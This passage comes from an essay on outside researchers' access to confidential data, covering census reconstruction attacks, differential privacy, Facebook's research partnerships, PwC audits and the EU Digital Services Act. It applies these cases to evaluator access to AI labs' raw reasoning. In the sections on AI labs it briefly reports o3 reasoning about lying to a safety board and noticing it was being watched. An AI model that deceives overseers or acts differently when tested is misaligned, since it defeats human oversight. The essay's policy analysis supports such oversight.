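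Japanese Americans suffered most from this. In 1942 the Bureau supplied small-area counts that helped the army remove them from the West Coast. In 1943 it also gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. The wartime law had suspended the usual protection, so an oath to obey the law would not have prevented the disclosure. Congress later strengthened Title 13, and in 1962 it stated explicitly that other agencies could not demand census returns or use them in court.

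A smaller controversy followed in 2004, when the public learned that the Bureau had tabulated people of Arab ancestry by city and postal code for the Department of Homeland Security. The tabulations used data that were already public and revealed no individual's answers, but they could still show an enforcement agency where to look for members of a particular group.

The public seems to have worried more about the government than about outside readers. Ruggles and Magnuson examined 230 articles on census privacy in four major newspapers, and only five mentioned a risk that someone outside the government would obtain people's answers. They also state that there is no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau using data from the census taken every ten years to reveal an identified person's answers. Someone who did so might well keep quiet, and the centers hold much besides that census. Still,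 the record gives little support to the idea that approved outsiders are the main source of leaks.

### Rebuilding records from published tables

Confidential records can also leak through statistics that look harmless. Suppose a census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures, has three residents, and suppose the Bureau withholds the average age of any group with only one member.

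| Group | Number | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 3 | 36 |
| Female | 2 | 37 |
| Male | 1 | withheld |
| White | 2 | 19 |
| Black | 1 | withheld |

The three ages add up to 3 × 36 = 108. The two female residents' ages add up to 2 × 37 = 74, so the male resident is 108 − 74 = 34. The two White residents' ages add up to 2 × 19 = 38, so the Black resident is 108 − 38 = 70 and must be female. The remaining resident is 108 − 34 − 70 = 4. The table thus reveals all three records: a White man of 34, a Black woman of 70 and a White girl of 4. The agency could have prevented this by withholding more of the averages, but an agency that publishes billions of figures can't easily tell which ones to withhold.

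The Bureau tried the same thing on the real 2010 census, for which it had published more than 150 billion statistics. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) turned 34 of the published tables into equations. A computer then searched for sets of individual records that satisfied all the equations. Each record contained a person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (whether the person was Hispanic).

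*Equitable differential privacy* gives the match rates from an early version of the experiment. The reconstructed records exactly matched the confidential ones for 46.48% of the population, or 70.98% when allowing age to be off by a year. The reconstructed records contain no names, so an attacker would also need an outside list of names, addresses, sexes and ages to identify people. The Bureau's researchers estimated that an attacker with an accurate list could identify 179 million people, or about 58% of the population.

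Critics doubted that these figures meant much. In a block with many residents, a guessed record such as "White woman aged 40" will often match someone. Ruggles and Magnuson, whose institute at the University of Minnesota supplies census data to researchers, argue that chance alone would produce most of the matches and that an outsider could not have told which records were correct. Muralidhar (2022) objects in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different names to the records.

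Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how far any two reconstructions of a block could differ. When ages were grouped into 38 bands, reconstructions of 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, could not differ at all. An attacker can do this calculation from public data alone, and so would know which blocks had been reconstructed exactly. For one Alabama block of 16 people, only one set of records fits the tables. The reconstructed records match a version of the census in which the Bureau had already swapped some households between places, so they are not always people's true answers.

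The researchers also tested whether an attacker could do better than guess that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity on their block. In the exactly reconstructed blocks, this guess would be wrong for 3.4 million people, and the attack inferred their answers with 95% accuracy. This largely answers the chance objection for that group, which is about 1% of the population. The headline figure of 58% is much less impressive because it includes many people whose race a stranger could have guessed.

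The experiment also supports keeping a running count of what researchers take out. With 32 tables, the attack could reconstruct the blocks of 82.9 million people with certainty, and adding the last two tables raised that number by 14.3 million. A reviewer who checked each table separately might have seen nothing wrong with either.

### Differential privacy and the ban on noise

For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published statistics can reveal about any one person. The agency adds random noise to its figures so that they would look much the same whether or not that person's record was in the data. Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person's record, and let M be the random procedure that turns a dataset into published figures. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible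 results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is small, the two probabilities must be close, which requires more noise.

Suppose the agency wants to publish the number of Black residents on the toy block, which is 1. It chooses ε = 0.69, so that e^ε is about 2. It can meet the definition by adding nothing with probability 1/3, adding or subtracting 1 with probability 1/6 each, adding or subtracting 2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving the probability at each step. The published figure will be 1 with probability 1/3. Without the 70-year-old woman's record, the true count would be 0, and the published figure would be 1 with probability 1/6, half as high. A neighbor who began with even odds that she was in the data could therefore become at most two-thirds sure.

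The protection weakens as the agency publishes more. Two independently noised counts of this kind could change the neighbor's odds by a factor of 4, and ten could change them by a factor of 1,024. The noise also makes the counts less accurate. An error of one or two people hardly matters in a county of 10,000, but it can make the count for a block of three useless. Ruggles and Magnuson cite studies suggesting that the Bureau's method introduced systematic biases that make the data less useful for research.

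On June 4, 2026, the US government banned the technique from the Bureau's publications. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids adding random values to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead make its figures coarser, for example by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026) and other leading researchers in the field predict less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. The toy block shows why withholding figures can fail, though a careful agency would withhold them more effectively.

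The ban does not cover outside researchers' papers from the data centers. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says these researchers may use other methods if they state that their views are their own. They may therefore use a protection that the Bureau has to give up, and the Bureau's output reviewers often require it for small areas.

In *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), Hart reports that Michael Hawes, a Bureau official, called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Choosing ε is also a policy decision, because no formula can determine how much privacy risk a more accurate count justifies.

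### Where the comparison with AI labs breaks down

Much of this system could also be used for raw reasoning. Thin clients, central servers and a running count of what leaves the system would suit transcripts as well as tax records, and proposals for computing enclaves for AI audits use a similar design. The oath would be harder to copy, because a lab can require an evaluator to sign a contract but cannot create a criminal penalty.

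The main difference is that the Bureau holds data about other people, whereas a lab holds evidence about itself. The Bureau loses nothing if the economist finds that factory wages fell. Even when researchers find errors in its surveys, its rules count their work as a benefit. A lab may lose customers or face regulation because of what an evaluator finds, so it has a reason to use the same rules to restrict scrutiny. It could use a benefit test to admit only evaluators whose work it found useful, and a scope rule to stop an evaluator studying cheating from following up signs of sabotage.

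The lab would also have more reason than the Bureau to be selective about which records it provides. The economist can reasonably assume that the Bureau has not removed records of factories that would embarrass it, but an evaluator reading transcripts chosen by a lab would need some way to check that the lab had not removed embarrassing ones.

The Census Bureau's methods for protecting published results work on numbers, but much of the evidence in raw reasoning lies in the exact words. When o3 reasoned about lying to a safety board, for example, the wording showed both the plan and the model's reason for it. Adding noise by changing words at random would falsify such a passage. A coarser version, such as "the model considered deceiving its overseers", would leave readers relying on the evaluator's paraphrase, much as customers now rely on a reasoning summary. An evaluator could safely publish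 a count of such passages, rounded if necessary, but readers could judge a passage for themselves only if the lab let the evaluator quote it. Limits on quotation therefore matter a great deal when outsiders read transcripts inside a lab.

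## Facebook's research partnerships and paid privacy audits

The Census Bureau has little to lose from what outside economists discover. Facebook, whose parent company was renamed Meta in 2021, was in a position more like an AI lab's, because many of the researchers who wanted its records were studying whether its products did harm. From 2014 onwards it tried several forms of outside access, and most failed in ways that an AI lab could repeat.

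### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends, so a few hundred thousand quiz-takers gave Kogan access to the data of tens of millions of people. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. EPIC, a US privacy group, puts the number of affected users at 87 million. Facebook knew about the transfer in 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*, but it became a public scandal only in March 2018.

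Facebook may have caught the problem early by applying its own rules. Investors suing the company allege in their *Fourth Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2025) that Facebook rejected Kogan's app for taking data it did not need, then overrode the rejection. The allegation is unproven. A federal judge let part of the suit go ahead in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Stuck With Part of Investors’ Cambridge Analytica Lawsuit* (2026). MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that the investors asked in August to represent a wider class of shareholders.

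Kogan is an exception to the pattern in the census record, where approved outsiders have hardly ever leaked anything, but nobody had approved him as a researcher. The quiz used an interface open to ordinary app developers, and no panel read a research proposal. Once the records had left Facebook's servers, the company could only ask for them to be deleted. A secure enclave would have made them very hard to take away. The scandal is therefore strong evidence against handing out bulk copies, but much weaker evidence against letting vetted readers work on the company's own computers.

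In spring 2018, Facebook cut back the data that outside programs could collect. This affected commercial developers, and academics also lost research tools.

### Social Science One

That April, Facebook also promised researchers a safer way to use its data. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, backed Social Science One, a scheme designed by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. Under their design, Facebook would hold the data but not choose the projects. A commission of senior academics would learn in confidence what data Facebook had, set the research topics and oversee the choice of projects. In return, its members gave up the right to publish from the data themselves. Charitable foundations would fund the researchers, who could publish without Facebook's approval.

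This solved much of the independence problem, because researchers did not depend on Facebook for money or for permission to publish. But the commission could not force Facebook to deliver the data, and the main dataset did not arrive until February 2020. Facebook was worried about privacy after Cambridge Analytica, so it added noise to the figures using differential privacy, as the Census Bureau did for the 2020 census.

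King and Persily described the result as one of the largest social science datasets ever built. It held more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links, including data on the types of people who had viewed and shared them. It covered only links with more than 100 public shares. Researchers later found that this cutoff could badly distort even simple statistics, though they at least knew about it.

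The researchers did not know that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's US users. It included only people who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear, as The New York Times reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Suppose a false story reaches 20 of 50 politically active users and 4 of 50 others. The true share is 24%, but a researcher who sees only the active users will report 40%.

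Researchers had worked with the data for about two years by then. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the discrepancy by comparing the dataset with figures on top posts that Facebook had released that August. Facebook blamed a technical error, which is plausible, since the company had published the figures that revealed the mistake. The researchers still had to rely on Facebook to correct the data. *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* describes how one team accepted Facebook's invitation to review the team's published work and get the corrected data.

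An AI lab could likewise give an evaluator incomplete transcripts without acting in bad faith. For example, its export program might skip runs that ended in an error, and those could include runs in which a model broke something. Facebook's dataset contained ten trillion numbers, but its size did not help anyone notice that half of the US users were missing. Giglietto needed a second set of figures to find the gap, and an evaluator would need something similar, such as a separate log of how many runs took place.

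### The NYU Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University asked volunteers to install a browser plugin that let the researchers see which ads appeared on the volunteers' Facebook pages, according to Tech Newsday's *FTC Shuts Down Facebook’s Claim For Stopping NYU Research*. Their project, Ad Observatory, could then check Facebook's political advertising without using a dataset that Facebook had prepared.

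In August 2021, Facebook banned both researchers' accounts, objecting to scraping, the automatic collection of data from web pages. According to Verdict, Facebook argued that the plugin broke terms of service it had introduced to comply with an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC had imposed that agreement after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app took data from people without their knowledge. Facebook was now citing the agreement to block a tool that people had chosen to install.

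Facebook's privacy concern had some merit. The company said the plugin also collected information about people who had not installed it. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public.

But the legal argument was wrong. The Hill's *FTC hits Facebook over ‘inaccurate’ explanation for banning researchers* reports that Samuel Levine, then running the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Zuckerberg within days. Levine said the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, he also acknowledged that Facebook had by then corrected the record. But he added that the FTC did not settle disputes between Facebook and third parties, so the rebuke did not restore the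 researchers' access.

Outsiders can rarely test a company's reason for refusing access as clearly as they could here, because Facebook had cited a public document and the agency that issued it was willing to contradict Facebook. They can seldom check an AI lab's claims about training secrets this way.

### The 2020 election studies

For the 2020 US election, Facebook offered academics the chance to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which was more ambitious than sharing a dataset. They could change what consenting users saw and survey them about their political views. King and Persily recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead the project, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then invited fellow members of Social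 Science One.

CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* explains that the 17 academics developed the research questions with Meta, and that Meta's employees ran the analyses on raw user data. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta says in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

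Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had the job of checking whether that was so. Wagner observed more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews and could read the project's emails, drafts and governing documents. In an article in *Science*, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) asked Wagner to explain this judgment.

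The academics had the final say on research design, methods, interpretation and the wording of the papers. They could check the code and watch over a shared screen as Meta's staff ran it. But Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them invent new features to test. They could put posts in chronological order, for example, but not try a new design that might reduce polarization. They never had the raw data on their own computers. Academics who want raw data from a platform often become temporary employees, but this team had ruled that out to avoid taking Meta's money.

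Wagner said that what Meta's researchers might know but not volunteer was still a "black box". Former employees said their old colleagues would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to mention anything beyond it. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, since another paper in the project was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. An evaluator inside an AI lab would face the same difficulty, because it cannot ask for a log it does not know exists.

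Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. This made sense because experiments are quicker to analyze and easier to place in a leading journal. But the first four papers, published in July 2023, led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to evidence that the platforms' key features "alone" do not cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they did, and *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation. The academics did stop Meta from releasing his statement before the papers.

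Two of Wagner's other observations apply directly to raw reasoning. Meta was fairly willing to share totals, such as how many people liked a false story, but much more reluctant to let academics study the words of individual posts, which Wagner attributed to public relations as well as privacy. Wagner also observed that refusing Meta's money protected the team's independence but meant that only academics whose universities could supply assistants and publicists could do the work.

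The experiment on Facebook's feed found that the platform's algorithm was not a major driver of misinformation during the election. This surprised many people because earlier research had found that Facebook amplified low-quality content, as an article republished by Information for Practice points out. In 2024 other researchers objected in *Science* that the experiment overlapped with temporary emergency changes Meta had made to its news feed to limit misinformation around the election. If so, the academics had compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

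Meta had publicly announced some of its emergency measures at the time. The academics stood by their findings, which they had presented as specific to that election period. The experiment could be sound and still give a poor picture of Facebook in an ordinary month. Similarly, an AI evaluator who tests a model while the lab is running temporary safeguards could mistake the results for the model's usual behavior, and would need a dated record of such changes to avoid this.

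### The closure of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle, a search tool that Facebook bought in 2016, gave journalists and academics a simpler way to study the platform. They could use it to see which public posts were attracting the most attention, without a joint project or company staff to run the analysis. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election.

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which in some ways contains more data. But users have to apply, and most news organizations do not qualify. No one had a right to keep using CrowdTangle, including reporters who had used it for years, because Meta had provided it voluntarily. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since given some researchers a legal right to platform data.

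### PwC's privacy assessments

Meanwhile, Facebook chose and hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy program. In 2012 Facebook had settled FTC charges that it misled users about privacy, and the resulting order required an independent assessment every two years.

In its report for the two years to February 11, 2017, PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. Facebook had learned about Cambridge Analytica during that period. Kogan's data collection began before the previous report's period ended, so it overlapped with two assessments.

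Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, traces much of the weakness to the type of audit, an attestation. Managers first assert that the company has certain controls, such as privacy training or a procedure for reviewing risks, and choose the criteria for judging them. The assessor then looks for evidence that supports the assertions. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar certification to letting athletes design their own high-jump bar and then confirming that they cleared it. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described its program as nine assertions supported by 61 controls.

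In another of Gray's examples, an assessor can confirm that a company has a strong password policy, or can try to create an account with a weak password and see whether the system accepts it. PwC tested Facebook's controls, but an accounting firm's "test" can be little more than asking employees whether a procedure exists. Gray found no sign in the published reports that the assessors had traced where users' data went, though the reports are too heavily redacted to be certain. Tracing the data might have revealed that an app had passed it to a political firm. Similarly, an auditor paid by an AI lab could confirm that the lab has a procedure for monitoring raw reasoning without ever reading any.

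The audit's scope was also narrower than an outsider would assume. In 2015 the FTC asked how PwC had dealt with companies that Facebook had bought. PwC answered that it had excluded those that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's privacy controls. It sent this answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left Facebook to forward it to the FTC, though it offered to speak to the agency directly.

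PwC depended on Facebook for the work, and even FTC veterans saw a potential conflict of interest. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap". No public evidence shows that PwC softened a finding to keep its client, and its contract with Facebook is not public. The audit's type and scope would probably have produced a favorable report even without any pressure.

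PwC's next report, which came after the scandal became public and the FTC reopened its investigation, was very different. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC said in June 2019 that it could not complete the assessment, but that if it had, it would have found the controls ineffective. It criticized how Facebook authorized outside developers and how it handled third parties' misuse of data, the weaknesses that Cambridge Analytica had exposed. It seems more likely that PwC looked harder once these weaknesses were public than that Facebook's controls changed between the two reports.

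In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new FTC order. That October, the FTC's chairman wrote to a senator that the agency had also stopped approving assessors who had been "insufficiently rigorous". The letter did not name PwC, but Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019) used earlier documents to identify PwC as the firm that had assessed Facebook.

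The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) corrects several of these faults. The assessor may not base any finding primarily on what Facebook's managers assert, and must name the evidence behind each finding and explain why it is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor. The order also explicitly includes WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014, in the assessments. Facebook still selects the assessor, but the FTC and an independent committee of Facebook's board must both approve the choice, and Facebook cannot dismiss the assessor unless a majority of that committee agrees. The committee also meets the assessor every quarter without management present.

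The first assessment under these rules reported gaps and weaknesses in the new privacy program, according to MLex. The old rules had not produced a critical report before the scandal, but one such report does not prove that the new rules work.

The order's approach to secrecy could also suit AI labs. If the FTC asks for the documents behind an assessment, the assessor must hand them over within ten days and may not withhold any as confidential or as trade secrets. Facebook can still keep sensitive material from the public, but it cannot use secrecy to stop the FTC from checking the assessor's work.

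## Vetted researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act

Facebook could delay a dataset, refuse an experiment or close a search tool because no law obliged it to share its records. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act now requires the largest online services to give researchers access to internal data when a public regulator approves the request.

The rule applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these services. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

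Researchers who want publicly visible data, such as public posts, still apply to the company. Those who want internal data must apply to a regulator and become "vetted researchers" for a single project. An AI model's raw reasoning is internal, so the vetted route is the closer legal analogy. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which it adopted in July 2025 and which took effect that October.

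### An application to the regulator

Suppose a psychologist at a German university wants to know whether a video app recommends extreme dieting videos to teenagers. Article 40 allows access only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, or on how well companies reduce them. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental well-being, so her topic fits easily.

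The psychologist must then work out what to ask for. Each company has to publish a catalog of its data, but the catalog need not be complete, and she may request data it leaves out. The Commission's examples include records of what individual users saw, the data behind recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries a feature on some users and compares them with others. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described the catalogs as underdeveloped and highly superficial. The psychologist therefore has to do some of the same guesswork as the academics who worked with Meta in 2020.

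Every EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the company has its EU base decides on the application. This is usually the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The psychologist can apply to it directly or through the German coordinator, which would make an initial assessment and pass the application on.

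The text of Article 40, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, sets seven conditions. The psychologist must:

- belong to a research organization, such as a university;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the project;
- show that she can keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that the project needs these data, for this length of time;
- use them only to study systemic risks or the measures against them;
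- commit to publishing her results free of charge.

Because she wants teenagers' viewing histories, she also needs a legal basis under EU privacy law and should assess the risks to those teenagers. In other ways the rules are more generous than the US Census Bureau's. Applicants don't have to live in the EU, and their research doesn't have to benefit the organization that holds the data.

The coordinator has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to either send the company a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data, or tell the psychologist why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay. It also publishes an overview of each request, so later applicants can see what others have obtained.

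### From file transfer to secure enclave

The reasoned request sets out when access begins and ends and what form it takes. The company may suggest a method, but the coordinator chooses. The company might transfer low-risk data as files, but the coordinator would probably require a secure enclave, run by the company or a third party, for teenagers' viewing histories.

The enclave's operator must document how it prevents unauthorized copying, give each researcher an individual login and keep logs of access. It must also supply enough computing power for the project. Without that, researchers could be granted access and still be unable to run their analysis.

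The company must also explain its data, for example with codebooks and changelogs. A changelog could have given the academics who studied Facebook in 2020 a dated record of its emergency measures. The company may not impose its own rules on data storage or deletion, or forbid standard analysis software, unless the reasoned request allows it. The rules do not give the company a right to approve findings before publication. But the coordinator can make a nondisclosure agreement between the company and the researcher a condition of access, and a broadly worded agreement could limit what the researcher can publish.

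The rules do less to ensure that the data are complete, since they don't require an independent check that the company has delivered everything requested. Regulators have separate powers to demand data and make a company explain its algorithms, but someone would first have to suspect that data were missing, as Fabio Giglietto did with Facebook's web-link dataset.

### The trade-secret clause

A company has 15 days after receiving a reasoned request to ask the coordinator to amend it. It can do this only if it does not have the data or if access would create "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.

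A company that objects to giving access because the data contains a trade secret must also argue that access would seriously weaken the secret's protection. This is harder to do if the researcher will work in an enclave under a duty of confidentiality.

The company must also propose an alternative, either another way to provide the same data or different data that are "appropriate and sufficient" for the purpose. Suppose the video app gives every video a score for each user, and the company says these scores would reveal how its recommendation algorithm works. It might offer to let the psychologist analyze the scores in an enclave, or offer a list of the videos each teenager saw, without scores. The list would be sufficient if she only wanted to count dieting videos, but not if she wanted to know whether the algorithm had favored them over other videos the teenagers might have liked.

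The coordinator has another 15 days to decide. It must consider whether the company has substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the chosen method of access already reduces the risk. It can consult experts who have no ties to either side. If the company does not answer the coordinator's questions in time, the coordinator decides without the answers. According to the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations should not lead to automatic refusal, but may justify changing how the company provides access, for example with stricter security.

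A similar clause for AI labs would make them justify their secrecy for each request. The risk of distillation would be a good reason not to send out transcripts in bulk, but a poor reason to stop an evaluator from reading a few hundred on the lab's own computers. If the lab argued that a single page could reveal a training method, it would have to explain why a confidentiality agreement and a check for secrets before publication would not be enough.

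The lab might offer reasoning summaries as the alternative data. Summaries could be enough to study which general approaches a model takes to a problem, but probably not to study whether it detects that it is being tested, because the evidence may be an odd word such as o3's "watchers". Under a clause like this, the regulator, not the lab, would decide whether a summary was enough.

The procedure's main weakness is that the regulator has 15 days to judge a technical claim from a company that knows far more about its own systems. Asking for more information does not extend the deadline. An overworked regulator might find it safer to accept the company's alternative.

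### Mediation and delay

A company that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can request mediation at its own expense. Mediation can delay access but cannot overrule the coordinator, which may decline to take part. If the coordinator takes part, it must check that the mediator is impartial and has relevant expertise, and it may invite the researcher to join. The mediator can end the process early if a party acts in bad faith. If the two sides reach an agreement, the coordinator takes it into account and changes the request where appropriate. If they do not agree, its earlier decision stands.

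| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for an amendment | company | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | company | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | coordinator and company | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | mediator | 40 working days |

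If every step takes the full time allowed, the psychologist waits about 33 weeks before the company has to start preparing her data.

Court cases could add to the delay, since mediation does not stop either side from suing. The Irish law firm Matheson advises in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a company which thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may need to quickly challenge the reasoned request itself. A researcher whose application fails has a narrower remedy. She has 14 days to ask for a review, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), the updated text of the relevant Irish law.

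### No approvals by September 2026

According to Weller's talk, no coordinator had approved an application for internal data by mid-September 2026, almost eleven months after the rules took effect. No company had therefore had reason to use the trade-secret clause. The clause is well designed on paper, but nobody yet knows how a regulator will respond when a large company says that a dataset would reveal its algorithm.

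In the best-documented refusal, the Irish regulator rejected a request for TikTok data on February 19, 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026), written by the applicants, describes the case. The decision took about 80 working days, so they must have applied almost as soon as the rules took effect. The regulator found that they had failed five of the seven conditions because they had not proved they were researchers or said enough about their commercial independence, security measures, need for the data, or plans for publishing results without exposing personal information.

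The applicants had written and spoken about Article 40 at conferences, so they knew the law better than most. Their application may still have been weak, and only their account is public. But they had no successful application to use as a model, and the regulator didn't publish guidance on the process until the month it refused them.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026. Most sought data from social media companies on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. The coordinators should have answered all 49 by about September 10, except where they extended the deadline. Weller reported a few days later that none had been approved, which suggests that many had failed, stalled or been sent back for more work.

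Weller described the coordinators as a major gatekeeper. They examine applications closely and may question researchers over several rounds before considering approval. Applicants need a data management plan and must meet international standards for information security, and anyone comparing several platforms must apply separately for each. *Data Access for Researchers*, from CELE, an Argentine research center on freedom of expression, criticizes the coordinators' wide discretion over whom to admit. Article 40 is an improvement because it moved the gatekeeping to a body that must give reasons and has no commercial interest in refusing, but it has not yet produced any data.

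Companies lobbied for tight limits before the rules existed. CCIA, a technology trade association, asked for strict safeguards on what researchers could request in *DSA Preserving fundamental rights when authorities and researchers access data* (2023), citing users' privacy and companies' trade secrets. Weller said platforms also portrayed researchers as too careless to trust with sensitive data, even though the platforms regularly sell data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) identifies a newer motive, stopping rival AI developers from training on the data without permission. AI labs hide raw reasoning for much the same reason.

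The two sides also disagree about what counts as data. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines the word, and argues that companies exploit this by offering only anonymized totals in predefined datasets. An AI lab could likewise offer a count of suspicious passages instead of the passages themselves. A law on access to raw reasoning would need to state that it covers the full text.

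### Enforcement over public data

The Commission has enforced researchers' right to public data more vigorously. In December 2025 it ruled for the first time that a company, X (formerly Twitter), had broken the Act. It found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. It fined X for these violations and for its misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate advertising archive.

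In 2021, Facebook used its terms of service to shut out the NYU researchers. The US Federal Trade Commission corrected Facebook's legal argument but could not restore the researchers' access. The European Commission can fine a company for using such terms, which gives researchers more protection.

In October 2025 the Commission also made a preliminary finding that Meta's and TikTok's procedures for obtaining public data were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision. TikTok replied that demands to relax its safeguards conflicted with EU privacy law. This objection has some merit for public data, but the delegated regulation largely resolves it for internal data, because its preamble treats a reasoned request as a legal obligation that justifies sharing the necessary personal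 information.

Bruns reports that X rejects about three-quarters of researchers' applications for public data, while TikTok approves about three-quarters. The applicants may differ, but a gap this large suggests that access depends heavily on the company's attitude. The approval rate is also a poor guide to the quality of the data, since TikTok approved most applicants and the Commission still criticized the data they received.

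Other companies have settled. AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, made commitments to the Commission on public data access. Such commitments are binding, and a company can use them to avoid a fine over the same issue.

### Annual audits under Article 37

The Act also requires a yearly independent audit, which gives a few outsiders much wider access than researchers get. Under Article 37, companies must answer auditors' questions and give them access to "all relevant data and premises". The auditors must keep what they learn confidential, and companies can remove confidential information from the published report.

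The auditors include large accounting and consulting firms. EY has audited Meta and Google, KPMG has audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audits Pornhub. The companies pay for the audits. To limit the conflict of interest, Article 37, which Prighter also reproduces, sets three rules:

- the auditor may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters for 12 months before the audit or 12 months after it;
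- the same firm may not audit a company under the Act for more than ten consecutive years;
- the fee may not depend on the result.

These rules address some of the weaknesses in PwC's assessments of Facebook, but a firm can still expect ten years of fees from one client. Unlike the FTC's 2019 order for Facebook, Article 37 doesn't require a regulator to approve the choice of auditor.

The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must explain why it could not audit any part of the company's duties that it left out. If the opinion is not simply "positive", the auditor also recommends specific changes. The company then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry these out. It can reject a recommendation if it justifies the decision in the report and describes any other measures it has taken.

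Pornhub's audits show that a paid auditor can criticize its client. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to verify users' ages across its site, arguing that verification would push people toward less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The repeated finding also shows the limits of an audit. Pornhub had kept its policy despite the first one, and only the Commission can punish the failures an auditor documents.

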